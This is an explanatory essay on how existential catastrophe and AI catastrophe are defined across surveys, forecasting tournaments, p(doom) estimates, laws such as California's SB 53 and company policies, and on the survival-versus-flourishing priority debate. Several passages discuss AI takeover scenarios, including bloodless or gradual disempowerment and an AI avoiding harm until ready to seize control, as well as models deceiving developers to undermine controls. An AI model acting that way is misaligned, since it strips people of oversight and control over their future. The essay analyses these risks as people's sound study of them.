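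Arepo also points out that everyone adopting a moral view on which larger populations aren't better could count as an existential catastrophe, since they might then see no reason to settle space. Arepo strongly favours the opposite view, but still thinks the vocabulary shouldn't settle the matter in advance. It would be clearer to ask separately how long civilisation will last and how good life will be. *Democratising Risk* similarly criticises an approach that counts failing to realise all of the future's potential value as a catastrophe. It describes definitions based on expected value as very similar to Bostrom's.

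Still, the broader use reflects a real insight, that people can lose most of their future without noticing. Suppose humanity's future had an expected value of 0.6 until a rushed treaty divided the stars among a few governments and permanently reduced that value to 0.05. About 92% of the expected value would be gone, even if everyone remained comfortable. This would also be a catastrophe by Greaves's test.

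But in that example something made humanity's prospects much worse. A civilisation that was never likely to do better than 0.05 has missed an opportunity rather than suffered a catastrophe. Cotton-Barratt and Ord also find it more natural to talk about events than about things that failed to happen. If life never appears on a planet where it could have, they would call this a missed eucatastrophe rather than a catastrophe lasting billions of years.

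It would therefore be clearer to call a large fall from humanity's actual prospects a catastrophe and the distance from the best feasible future a shortfall, even though the shortfall may well matter more. If a happy world and an empty one are both "existential catastrophes", most people can no longer learn what they need to know from the term. Cotton-Barratt and Ord themselves recommend saying "extinction risk" whenever that simpler term will do.

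Even with a suitable baseline, any threshold leaves out smaller losses that may matter. In an example from *Beyond Existential Risk*, terrorists with advanced bioweapons have a 1% chance of wiping out humanity this century. A strong world government would remove that risk but permanently make civilisation 5% less valuable. If a surviving civilisation would otherwise be worth 100, the expected value is 99 without the world government and 95 with it. Creating the government is the worse choice, although the loss wouldn't count as an existential catastrophe at either of Greaves's thresholds. The essay proposes a much lower threshold for what deserves attention, and uses the term "grand challenges" for events in which people's decisions could change the future's expected value by at least 0.1%.

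How often the choice of threshold matters depends on how possible futures are distributed. Bostrom has written that the concept of existential risk is most useful if likely futures are either very good or very bad, and less useful if many plausible futures lie in between. One commenter on *Against Maxipok*, a summary of the essay, suspects that most lock-ins that lead away from the best futures would leave less than 10% of the possible value. If so, it makes little difference whether the threshold is a loss of 50% or 90%, since most of these lock-ins would exceed both. A future divided between groups with different values is a plausible exception. If half the galaxies go to people who use them well and half to people who waste them, the future could have about half the possible value.

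### Would a purely factual definition be better?

Cotton-Barratt and Ord have each suggested to Greaves that a definition without value judgements might have advantages. It might make existential risk easier to discuss for scientists who avoid openly moral language, and it might help people with opposed moral views agree on whether a catastrophe had happened.

Greaves is not convinced by either reason. Scientists could keep the general concept as it is and separately study particular dangers, such as a lock-in enforced by AI, in more factual terms. A factual definition also wouldn't end disagreement, because people who agreed that an existential catastrophe had occurred might still disagree about how bad it was. Under a definition based on value, they disagree instead about which events qualify, though they agree that existential catastrophes are terrible. Greaves doesn't think either disagreement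 is clearly easier to discuss.

A factual definition would also misclassify some outcomes. Suppose an existential catastrophe is any outcome in which AI systems hold all military power and no human institution can ever remove them. This definition would include a world that people chose freely and in which they flourish, but leave out a permanent human dictatorship. Making an exception for good AI rulers and adding cruel human ones would make the definition depend on value judgements again.

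Adding factual conditions to a value-based definition, as Greaves does with permanence, is more promising. Each condition makes the term more informative but also narrower, so people who think the danger lies elsewhere may reject the definition. Sienicki and Sienicki's definition of permanent disempowerment would work well as a condition for AI, because people can investigate whether it applies without first agreeing on what the future is worth.

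## What do surveys, forecasts and laws count as a catastrophe?

Most surveys and laws about AI define a catastrophe by deaths or damage, and rarely by how much of humanity's future is lost. The results depend heavily on the threshold. For *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of AI experts in May and June 2026. The median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do at least $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median chance that AI would cause the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period by 2050 was 1% if AI progresses slowly and 5% if it progresses rapidly.

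Ten per cent of humanity is more than 800 million people, so the second threshold is about 16 million times as many deaths as the first. A newspaper could call either event an AI catastrophe, and so report the risk as 62% or as 1%.

### Expert forecasts from 2026

In the panel's slow scenario, AI remains a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid scenario, it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks by 2030. The table shows the median expert's estimate of the chance that AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of humanity.

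| By | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

None of these figures measures the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment. A catastrophe that killed 10% of humanity could leave more than seven billion people free to rebuild, and an AI that took over without killing anyone wouldn't count as a catastrophe.

The panel also answered a question about political freedom, which people can lose without anyone dying. The median expert gives roughly a 25% chance that, if AI progresses rapidly, two of the eight democracies among the world's ten largest economies will become authoritarian by 2040. This outcome is closer to a loss of self-government, but the question doesn't cover whether the change would be permanent, and other humans would still be in charge.

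The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes an earlier round in which the panel rated AI on the Technological Richter Scale, which the forecaster Nate Silver devised to compare the importance of technologies. On average, experts gave AI a 35% chance of ranking with electricity by 2040, a 24% chance of ranking with agriculture, and an 11% chance of ranking with the rise of humans. The scale measures the size of AI's effects, not whether they are good, so an AI takeover and the beginning of a eutopia could both reach the top level.

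On a separate question, about 58% of experts expected AI to have a positive overall impact on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 42% of the public. A person could give that answer and still expect humans to lose control after those 20 years.

### What AI researchers answered in 2023

The best-known figures come from an older survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024). The team tried to contact every researcher they could find who had recently published at one of six leading AI venues, and 2,778 of them (15%) took part.

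In one question, respondents had to assume that machines will eventually do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, then divide 100% between five possible long-run effects on humanity: extremely good (for example, rapid growth in human flourishing), on balance good, more or less neutral, on balance bad, and extremely bad (for example, human extinction).

Respondents' median estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome was 5%, and the mean was 9%. About 38% put the chance at 10% or more. But 68% thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, and 64% gave some chance to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes.

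These five outcomes are ranked by value, but respondents had to decide for themselves where most futures belong. In comfortable custody, for example, an AI looks after everyone but never lets them share in running the world. One researcher might call that good on balance and another extremely bad. The top category, "extremely good", is also so broad that it includes both common-sense utopia and the best feasible future, although Moorhouse and MacAskill think most of the possible value lies between them. The survey therefore doesn't show how likely researchers think a near-best future is.

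Each respondent also received one of three questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

| Cause and period in the question | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances, at any time | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI, at any time | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

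The wording combines two levels. Suppose a researcher expects a 1% chance of extinction and a 9% chance of comfortable custody. They should answer 10% if they think custody is about as severe as extinction, and 1% if they don't. A reader couldn't tell from the answer alone whether it included custody.

The answers are also not fully consistent. Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause extinction or disempowerment, so the probability of those outcomes from loss of control can't be higher than their probability from AI advances overall. Yet the median estimate for loss of control was twice as high. Different people answered each version, so no individual contradicted themselves, but the wording may have affected the result.

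Grace and colleagues suggest that by "extremely bad" respondents mostly meant extinction or severe disempowerment, because the medians are similar. The means are further apart, at 9% for "extremely bad" outcomes and 16.2% for extinction or severe disempowerment. Some researchers may not think every kind of disempowerment is extremely bad, or people may give smaller numbers when five answers have to add up to 100%.

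The format of a question can matter far more than this. In another study, which Grace and colleagues cite, college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on the format. Their estimates were much lower when they first saw examples of the odds of other unlikely events.

Some researchers object to the survey's questions. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part because he thought many of them took the perspective of people who already believe in existential risk. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey addresses a related worry, that concerned researchers were more likely to reply. The invitation didn't mention risk, and respondents who had given the subject little thought also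 had a median of 5%. This is good evidence that a few worried people didn't produce the result, but it doesn't show that respondents would have brought up extinction unprompted.

Other evidence suggests that most wouldn't have. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that only 3% of researchers were most worried about existential risk when they could describe their worries in their own words. The two surveys are compatible, because someone can put a 5% chance on extinction and still worry most about something that is already happening.

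Researchers have since asked very different groups nearly the same question. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the median answer before a Harvard event on AI risk was between 40% and 60%. The audience had chosen to attend, and the organisers had slightly changed the question's wording.

In November 2026, Kauk asked 241 AI models the original question (*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, 2026). Their median answer was 10%. The middle 90% of answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for the human researchers. The models' agreement is weak evidence about the risk, because their training data probably included the published surveys. About 18% of their explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters.

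### How forecasting tournaments define extinction

Forecasting tournaments need outcomes a judge could verify, so they usually define catastrophe by population loss. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, who are people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. Rose Hadshar, writing with the institute, gives the median forecasts for AI.

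| Outcome caused by AI by 2100 | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10% of humans die within five years | 2.13% | 12% |
| The human population falls below 5,000 | 0.38% | 3% |

Both groups thought the first outcome was at least four times as likely as the second, so confusing the two can distort a comparison by more than the size of many real disagreements. Hadshar lists Ord's estimate of a 10% existential risk from AI beside the extinction forecasts, but notes that Ord's estimate uses a broader definition and covers a longer period.

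A population count misses losses in which nobody dies. The earlier example of a plague that kills nine in ten people would easily count as a catastrophe in the tournament, but the bloodless coup that installs a permanent dictatorship wouldn't. If Greenblatt is right that only about a quarter of AI takeovers would end in human extinction, a question about extinction leaves out the other three-quarters. A strict count can also include too much, such as Akova's case in which humanity freely chooses to upload itself.

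No one can reward a forecaster for correctly predicting extinction, so the tournament's organisers used reciprocal scoring, in which forecasters earn points for predicting each other's answers. The forecasters who scored best gave lower estimates of the risk. That could mean they were better forecasters, or that the superforecasters were a small group who already knew each other's views.

In 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 11 people who were sceptical about AI risk and 11 who were concerned about it to work through their disagreement for eight weeks. The two groups ended almost as far apart as they began. The institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the median sceptic put the chance of AI causing an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 0.12%, while the median concerned participant put it at 20%.

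Apart from extinction, the definition included only a collapse that kept the world economy below $1 trillion a year, or the population below a million, for at least a million years. An AI takeover followed by an economic boom, with billions of people still alive, would not have counted.

The groups nearly agreed when the question covered the next thousand years and counted extinction, large falls in population and very low wellbeing. The sceptics' median estimate was 30% and the concerned group's 40%. Both the period and the list of outcomes had changed, so it is unclear which change mattered more.

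The participants also estimated when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future. The concerned group's median date was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. A typical sceptic therefore thought an AI-caused existential catastrophe this century very unlikely (0.12%) but still expected humans to give up or lose the leading role eventually. Someone who regards that outcome as a disaster in itself would find little reassurance in the low estimate.

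### One person, several values of p(doom)

People often summarise their view of AI risk as "p(doom)", the probability that AI ends in disaster. One person can have several such probabilities. In 2023, Christiano published separate estimates for a takeover, for mass death and for lasting damage to humanity's future in *I’m often asked*:

- **AI takeover: 22%.** *Graphical representations of Paul Christiano's doom model* divides this into a 15% chance that AI systems built by humans take over and a 7% chance that later systems, built by AI, do so.
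- **Most humans die within ten years of powerful AI: 20%.** This consists of 11% because of a takeover and 9% for other reasons, such as a more destructive war.
- **Humanity irreversibly damages its future within ten years of powerful AI: 46%.** This adds the 22% chance of takeover, the 9% chance of mass death for other reasons, and a 15% chance of other permanent mistakes, such as creating a dystopia or making unwise commitments.

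These categories overlap, so adding 22%, 20% and 46% would count some disasters two or three times. The 46% total can be divided into four parts that don't overlap.

| | Most humans die | Most humans survive |
|---|---|---|
| AI takes over | 11% | 11% |
| AI doesn't take over | 9% | 15% |

In more than half of the futures that Christiano considers irreversibly damaged, most people survive the first ten years. His risk estimate would be 20% in a survey that covered only deaths and 22% in one about takeover. None of his three main figures is a probability of extinction, since more than 1.5 billion people would still be alive if 80% of humanity died. Christiano blurs this distinction when he calls a 9% chance that most humans die an "additional extinction probability".

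Others often drop these distinctions when they quote the numbers. TechRadar's *Will AI spell doom for humanity?* put a 50% chance of doom in its headline, although Christiano had also given a 10–20% chance of an AI takeover that leaves many or most people dead. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives his estimate as 46%, in a list that begins with researchers' average "extinction risk" of 14.4%. The 46% is his estimate of the chance of an irreversibly damaged future, and the 14.4% includes severe disempowerment. The work acknowledges that people define doom differently, but a reader who compared the two numbers might wrongly conclude that Christiano thought extinction about three times as likely as the average researcher did.

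Other public estimates don't specify a level. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, put the risk of a catastrophe "on the scale of human civilization" at 10% to 25%. It also quotes Bengio's estimate of a 20% chance that AI "turns out catastrophic". A war that killed a billion people would fit both descriptions, even if civilisation later recovered completely.

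It helps to define doom before estimating its probability because, as Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne point out in *AI Survival Stories*, a stricter definition has a lower probability. They distinguish extinction, near-extinction, loss of autonomy and loss of control, and count the first three as failures to survive. They don't count the fourth, in which an AI has political control over humanity but leaves people a good deal of freedom in their personal lives. Living comfortably under an AI's control might therefore not count as doom for them.

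### Thresholds in laws and company policies

Legal definitions of catastrophe begin at a much smaller scale. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, applies to developers of the most advanced AI models. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evades the control of its developer or user.

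New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, she and the legislature agreed on amendments that largely followed California's approach.

The 62% figure in the 2026 expert forecasts covers a different set of events from the California law, although the law's threshold resembles the smaller disaster in those forecasts. The law sets a threshold for damage that is a hundred times lower and has a narrower list of causes. The forecasters most often expected a major harm event to come from cyberattacks or from errors AI introduced into critical infrastructure. An ordinary software error at a power station could kill 60 people without meeting any of the law's three conditions.

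The European Union's main definition sets no comparable death toll. Its AI Act defines systemic risk by a model's reach and its possible effects on public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, helps companies comply with the Act and names four risks that signatories must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Loss of control depends on whether humans can still reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, so a developer could identify it before anyone died.

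Company policies have used higher numbers. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025 version) defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy (2023) gave thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as examples of catastrophe. Even these thresholds are tiny compared with extinction, since five thousand deaths would be less than one in a million of the people now alive.

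The table applies several of these measures to three imaginary cases caused by AI. In the first, a criminal uses an AI model to make a chemical weapon that kills 60 people. In the second, AI-designed diseases kill 15% of humanity in a year, but civilisation recovers. In the third, nobody dies, but people hand over more and more decisions to AI until they can never regain control.

| Measure | 60 deaths | 15% of humanity dies | Slow, bloodless loss of control |
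|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Yes | Yes | No |
| OpenAI's 2025 definition of severe harm | No | Yes | No, unless economic damage is vast |
| Smaller event in the 2026 expert forecasts | Yes | Yes | No |
| Catastrophe in the 2022 tournament | No | Yes | No |
| Extinction in the 2022 tournament | No | No | No |
| Extinction or disempowerment in Grace and colleagues' survey | No | No | Yes, if the respondent thinks it similarly severe |
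| Christiano's irreversibly damaged future | No | No, because humanity recovers | Probably, if it happens within ten years |

A sudden takeover might exceed California's threshold even if nobody died, because an AI that seized power would probably take more than $1 billion in property. The third case does not meet the threshold because it involves no such incident. Instead, people sell their companies, delegate their work and approve each change, as in gradual disempowerment.

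Requiring a single incident can also exclude harm that adds up across many ordinary ones. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that cybercrime losses reported to the FBI reached nearly $21 billion in 2025, and the median expert expects $70 billion in 2031 if AI progresses rapidly. Most of these losses could come from frauds that are each far too small to count as a catastrophe.

### Why lawmakers count deaths and damage

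Lawmakers have good reasons to accept these gaps. A court can establish how many people died, and a company can work out in advance what it has to prevent. But nobody could prove in court that humanity had lost 50% of its expected future value, or that the loss was permanent.

People with opposed values can also agree on a law based on countable harms. A total utilitarian, a religious conservative and someone who cares only about people alive today can all support preventing a chemical attack. If the law instead protected humanity's potential, officials would have to decide which futures fulfilled that potential, and some might use that power to impose their own ideal.

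Low thresholds also make sense because a law that applied only after extinction would have nobody left to enforce it. If a model helps someone kill 60 people, the incident may reveal a weakness that could later lead to millions of deaths. California's law mainly requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. These duties are light enough to justify a much lower threshold than a ban on AI development might need.

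But a warning system based on deaths works only if some deaths occur before the catastrophe, and an AI system preparing to take control might avoid causing any until it was ready. SB 53 partly addresses this by requiring developers to report a model that deceives them to undermine their controls, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour. This applies even if nobody is hurt, but only if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk, which the law defines using the threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.

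Laws could also cover whether people keep control of AI, which inspectors could check without judging the value of the future. Lawmakers could require regular tests of whether operators can shut down an AI system, whether public services can run without it, and whether officials can reverse its decisions. The tests would have to cover whole institutions as well as individual models, because even if a company can switch off all its systems, the hospitals and power grids that depend on them might not be able to keep running.

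## Should AI safety work aim at survival or at something higher?

A legal threshold for AI damage, or a test of whether a hospital can run without AI, protects a minimum level of safety. People who do or fund AI safety work also have to decide how far above that minimum to aim. They could devote all their effort to preventing a catastrophe, or some of it to improving the futures in which humanity avoids one. MacAskill argues in the introduction to Forethought's series on better futures that the two goals deserve comparable priority. Members of the EA Forum, a site for people who want to do good as effectively as possible, debated a similar choice for a week in *Existential Choices Debate Week* (2025).

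### Surviving times Flourishing

In Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025), MacAskill and Philip Trammell split the expected value of the future into two factors. Surviving, or *S*, is the probability that nothing this century all but guarantees a future of nearly zero value. "Nearly zero" means within 0.001 of extinction's value of 0. Flourishing, or *F*, is the expected value of the future if humanity survives in this sense. The futures that fail the test add almost nothing, so:

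*EV* ≈ *S* × *F* + (1 − *S*) × 0 = *S* × *F*

A future can count as "survival" here even if no people stay alive. If an AI killed everyone and then built a civilisation worth 0.05, that would be survival with a low *F*. MacAskill and Trammell admit that this can be unintuitive. They considered separating futures that humans control from the rest, but found that line very blurry.

Other definitions treat AI risk as a threat to the quality of the future rather than to survival. The debate week compared reducing the chance of "our extinction" with improving the futures in which we survive. One participant in *Discussion thread existential choices debate week* placed nearly all AI risk in the second category, arguing that intelligent life from Earth would continue even if AI killed every human. They also doubted that the question could guide choices, since much of the work people do affects both.

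With MacAskill's figures for today's prospects, *S* = 0.8 and *F* = 0.1, the expected value is 0.08. Ending all risk of not surviving would raise *S* to 1 and the expected value to 0.1, a gain of 0.02. Perfecting the futures in which we survive would raise *F* to 1 and the expected value to 0.8, a gain of 0.72, which is 36 times as large. Raising *F* from 0.1 to 0.125 would do as much good as ending all risk of not surviving.

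In general, ending the risk gains *F*(1 − *S*) and perfecting flourishing gains *S*(1 − *F*), so the ratio between them is:

*S*(1 − *F*) ÷ *F*(1 − *S*)

This is greater than 1 exactly when *S* − *SF* > *F* − *SF*, which simplifies to *S* > *F*. So flourishing is the larger problem only for someone who thinks humanity is closer to certain survival than to the best feasible future.

| View | *S* | *F* | Gain from ending the risk | Gain from perfecting flourishing | Ratio |
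|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MacAskill's illustration | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.72 | 36 |
| Cautious end of MacAskill and Trammell's range | 0.65 | 0.5 | 0.175 | 0.325 | 1.9 |
| Survival is unlikely, and so is a great future | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 1 |
| AI probably destroys everything, but survivors almost certainly reach utopia | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.0025 | 0.003 |

At the other end of MacAskill and Trammell's range, with *S* at 0.99 and *F* at 0.01, the ratio is 9,801. Their overall guess is about 100.

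These ratios compare the gains from solving each problem completely, which nobody can expect to do. The ratios stay the same when comparing the removal of 1% of each problem, but not when comparing the addition of one percentage point to each factor. With MacAskill's numbers, an extra point of *F* is worth 0.008 and an extra point of *S* is worth 0.001, so the advantage of raising *F* falls from 36 times to 8 times.

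Progress on either factor also makes progress on the other more valuable. Achieving both goals would gain 0.92, more than the 0.74 total from achieving each one alone. If humanity were already on course for the best feasible future, ending the 20% risk would be worth 0.2 instead of 0.02. Someone who expects work on flourishing to succeed therefore has more reason to care about survival.

### When survival looks unlikely

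MacAskill says his argument fails for people who think doom is very likely. A commenter on Forethought's series objected that nobody who studies alignment closely can put the risk below 10%, but with *F* at 0.1, flourishing is the larger problem whenever the risk is below 90%.

The disagreement with Soares and Yudkowsky is harder to resolve. They think AI will very probably kill everyone, and Soares treats utopia as practically certain if people aim superintelligence well. Someone who holds both views has a low *S* and a high *F*, as in the last row of the table. Nearly all the value they could gain comes from survival, so they can accept MacAskill's arithmetic without changing their priorities.

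Someone who thinks survival is unlikely might find work on flourishing attractive if they also expect a poor future. Suppose *S* is 0.01 and *F* is 0.001. Eliminating all the risk would multiply the expected value by 100, and so would raising *F* from 0.001 to 0.1. For someone who thinks the risk is only 20%, eliminating it would multiply the expected value by only 1.25.

But a pessimist would struggle to find such a project, because work on flourishing helps only if humanity survives. If extinction is the expected outcome, humanity survives mainly in worlds where something unexpected happened, such as a coup that ended the race to build superintelligence, an attack that destroyed the data centres, or a collapse of civilisation before superintelligence was built. Today's political and economic trends would be a poor guide to those worlds, and a law on digital minds might not survive a coup.

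These worlds would also differ, so the same project could help in some and do harm in others. For example, a campaign might shift power from AI companies to governments. This could improve the future if humanity survived because governments acted with unusual wisdom, but make it worse if humanity survived only because governments blundered into a nuclear war that stopped AI development.

Some lucky escapes would change less. If survival depended on chance in a single training run, for example, the rest of the world might look much as expected. But a pessimist usually can't tell which escape to plan for. That is a good reason to concentrate on survival, even for someone who thinks the best futures are hundreds of times better than ordinary ones.

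### Are the worlds that need saving worth less?

Forethought's supplement also argues that survival work may be worth less than it seems, because a world that needs saving is probably in bad shape. In its example, the world is equally likely to be well run or badly run. The well-run world has an *F* of 0.19 and a 2% risk of catastrophe, while the badly run one has an *F* of 0.01 and a 38% risk. On average, *F* is 0.1 and the risk is 20%.

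Now suppose someone learns that their work prevented a catastrophe. This is much more likely to happen in the badly run world, so the chance that they live there rises from 50% to 95% (0.38 ÷ (0.38 + 0.02)). The expected value of the future they saved is then:

0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.19 = 0.019

The 0.019 is about a fifth of the 0.1 they would have expected before. Half of it comes from the 5% chance that they saved a well-run world.

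Commenters on the series question whether danger and poor prospects are so closely linked. One points out that competition drives much of the risk from AI but has also driven much of human progress, and that a single all-powerful state might be safer but have worse prospects. Another says their estimate of the risk depends mostly on technical questions, such as how hard alignment is, which seem unrelated to how good a surviving society would be. MacAskill replies that if one person's work made the difference, alignment must have been possible, yet nobody else had done enough, and he thinks a world like that is badly run.

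His reply explains why some connection is likely, but not how strong it is. The fivefold reduction comes from made-up numbers, and the connection could even be reversed. For example, a discovery that gets far more out of each computer might make AI dangerous faster, but it could also let a surviving civilisation create more value with the same resources. MacAskill and Trammell think the argument about badly run worlds is stronger, though they call this debatable.

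Humanity could survive this century without reaching existential security. A commenter argues that humanity may be much further from lasting safety than *S* implies. MacAskill answers that danger in later centuries reduces the value of work on survival and work on flourishing equally, so the comparison between them doesn't change. He also thinks that reducing this later danger, for example by helping people make wiser decisions, would look more like work on flourishing.

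Another commenter would rather rely on settling other planets. If five settlements each had an independent 10% chance of dying out in some period, the chance of all five dying out would be 1 in 100,000. Settling other planets would protect well against an asteroid, but less well against a misaligned AI that could reach every settlement.

The model also assumes that *F* is positive. If *F* were −0.1 because of widespread suffering, raising *S* from 0.8 to 0.9 would lower the expected value from −0.08 to −0.09. One commenter therefore considers it safer to improve the future than to raise the chance of survival. But any single attempt to improve the future could also backfire, as MacAskill agrees. Giving digital minds political rights might do so, for example. A critic of the series replies that preventing extinction is one of the most reliable ways to promote flourishing.

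### Maxipok and the all-or-nothing future

Bostrom's rule of thumb, maxipok, is that altruists should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", one without an existential catastrophe. In MacAskill's terms, this roughly means raising *S* and ignoring *F*. In *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Assadi argue that the rule can lead people to neglect valuable work or even do harm.

They separate an action's effect on catastrophe risk from its effect on the future if there is no catastrophe. Let *P* be the probability of avoiding an existential catastrophe and *K* the expected value of the future if humanity avoids one. If *P*₀ and *K*₀ describe what happens when someone simply wastes their time or money, and *P*₁ and *K*₁ describe what happens when they act, then:

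*EV*₁ − *EV*₀ = (*P*₁ − *P*₀) × *K*₀ + *P*₁ × (*K*₁ − *K*₀)

The first part is the action's existential impact and the second is its trajectory impact. For the strong world government, which ends a 1% risk of extinction from bioweapons but costs civilisation 5% of its value, the two parts are (with a surviving civilisation otherwise worth 1):

(1 − 0.99) × 1 + 1 × (0.95 − 1) = 0.01 − 0.05 = −0.04

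Anyone who follows maxipok strictly would count the gain of 0.01, ignore the loss of 0.05 and create the government. But if the bioweapons carried a 10% risk, the government would be worth creating even after counting the loss, because the gain of 0.10 would exceed the loss of 0.05.

Following Maxipok would rarely be a mistake if such trade-offs were rare. They would be rare under an assumption MacAskill and Assadi call Dichotomy, which holds that almost every possible future is either close to worthless or close to some very high value, whatever people do. People could then make much difference only by shifting probability from the near-worthless futures to the high-value ones. MacAskill and Assadi examine three arguments for Dichotomy.

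Bostrom has suggested that many sufficiently good civilisations would gradually approach the best possible path. If so, a civilisation that could achieve 1% of the possible value might go on to achieve 90%.

Growing wealth is one reason this might happen. People soon run out of useful things to buy for themselves, but they can always do more good for others, so very rich people with even a weak wish to do good might spend nearly everything on it. MacAskill and Assadi reply that some selfish desires never run out, such as wanting to live as long as possible or to collect galaxies as people now collect stamps. If many people want to be the richest person alive, no amount of wealth will satisfy all of them. People with moral aims might also spend their galaxies on temples to the wrong god, and an immortal dictator might not care what is right.

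A more hopeful possibility is that people who want to do whatever turns out to be right could share their evidence and come to agree. But this wouldn't work for people attached to particular causes. Someone who wants to help chickens and someone who wants to help cows may agree on every fact and still disagree about which to help.

If value has a low ceiling, so that no future can be much better than common-sense utopia, most societies that survive might come close to the maximum. The ceiling would have to fall within a narrow range, low enough that most surviving societies could approach it but high enough that the present world isn't already near it. If suffering has no such limit, people could still do a great deal of good by making a terrible future less terrible.

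**The best use of resources is far better than any other.** MacAskill and Assadi use "valorium" for whatever produces the most value from a given amount of matter and energy. If valorium is thousands of times better than the alternatives, a civilisation that makes it has a superb future, and a future without it is worth almost nothing by comparison.

The evidence is mixed on how much better life could feel. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of love's ecstasy, and Dostoevsky said something similar about the moments of bliss that came with his epilepsy. But feelings often grow much more slowly than their causes. A light, for example, has to become many times stronger before it looks twice as bright.

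MacAskill and Assadi also ask readers to choose between ten years as good as the best experiences of their lives and three days of the best experience physically possible, followed by neutral experience for the rest of the ten years. Ten years is about 1,200 times as long as three days, so anyone who clearly prefers the first option must think the best possible experience is less than about 1,200 times as good as the best they have known. MacAskill and Assadi find the first option better or the choice unclear, but they admit that this may reflect a lack of imagination and remain agnostic about the argument.

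Even if valorium exists, a future divided between different groups could fall anywhere between the extremes. Giving the groups that make valorium a slightly larger share of the galaxies would improve such a future without preventing a catastrophe.

How much the future's value could vary depends on the number of groups. Suppose each group has an independent 10% chance of using its galaxies well. With three groups of equal size, the future could be worth 0, a third, two-thirds or 1. With 10,000 groups, it would almost certainly be worth between 0.09 and 0.11. Most surviving futures would then be about equally good, as Dichotomy requires, and no single group would have much effect on the total. But a change that affected all the groups, such as a widely shared moral idea, could still improve the future by raising the 10% chance.

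Uncertainty also counts against Dichotomy. Someone who gives it a 50% chance and otherwise expects a wide range of futures should still expect many futures in between, unless the best futures would be far more valuable if Dichotomy is true. That possibility could then dominate the calculation. MacAskill and Assadi warn that this reasoning has no reasonable stopping point. If a theory on which valorium is a thousand times better than the alternatives outweighs more moderate theories, then a less likely theory on which it is a hundred thousand times better may outweigh that one.

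Defenders of maxipok could also argue that only extinction has permanent effects, since wars, dictatorships and changes in values might leave no trace after a million years. If so, the right rule would be to keep some civilisation descended from ours alive. MacAskill and Assadi point out that this rule would give no reason to work on AI alignment, because an AI that killed everyone could build a lasting civilisation of its own. People who defend maxipok usually consider alignment urgent, so they can't easily use this argument. MacAskill and Assadi also think that lock-in, which would give events other than extinction lasting effects, is at least as likely this century as extinction.

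### A rule that people can follow

Bostrom offered maxipok only as a rule of thumb, which can be useful even if it sometimes gives the wrong answer. To replace it, critics need a rule that busy people can follow with better results. The world-government case proves that maxipok can fail, but it doesn't show how often, or how anyone would recognise such a case in time.

One critic of MacAskill and Assadi suspects that most harmful lock-ins would destroy more than 90% of the value of the future. If so, they already count as existential catastrophes, and someone following maxipok would try to prevent a permanent dictatorship or a disastrous division of the stars. The rule would still overlook smaller permanent losses and any chance to make a good future better. It is therefore a reasonable first guide, but a poor reason to dismiss projects with other aims.

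Survival is also easier to agree on. The United States, China and Russia might all promise not to do anything that could end the world, because each can keep its own ideas about what should happen afterwards. They are much less likely to agree on the rights of digital minds or on a process for choosing humanity's values. If one group tries to settle such questions, its rivals may think it is trying to seize control of the future and may race to stop it, which would make catastrophe more likely. MacAskill's idea of viatopia partly answers this concern, since people can agree to keep their options open without agreeing on a destination. But they would still have to agree on who makes decisions in the meantime.

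### Can anyone improve the far future?

Priorities should depend on a problem's size, how many people already work on it, and how much progress more work would bring. MacAskill and Trammell guess that flourishing is 10 to 100 times as neglected as survival. Most people want to avoid dying, but few care as much about how distant galaxies are used. By the US government's usual measure, Americans would be willing to pay more than $1 trillion to remove a 0.1% chance of a catastrophe that would kill them all.

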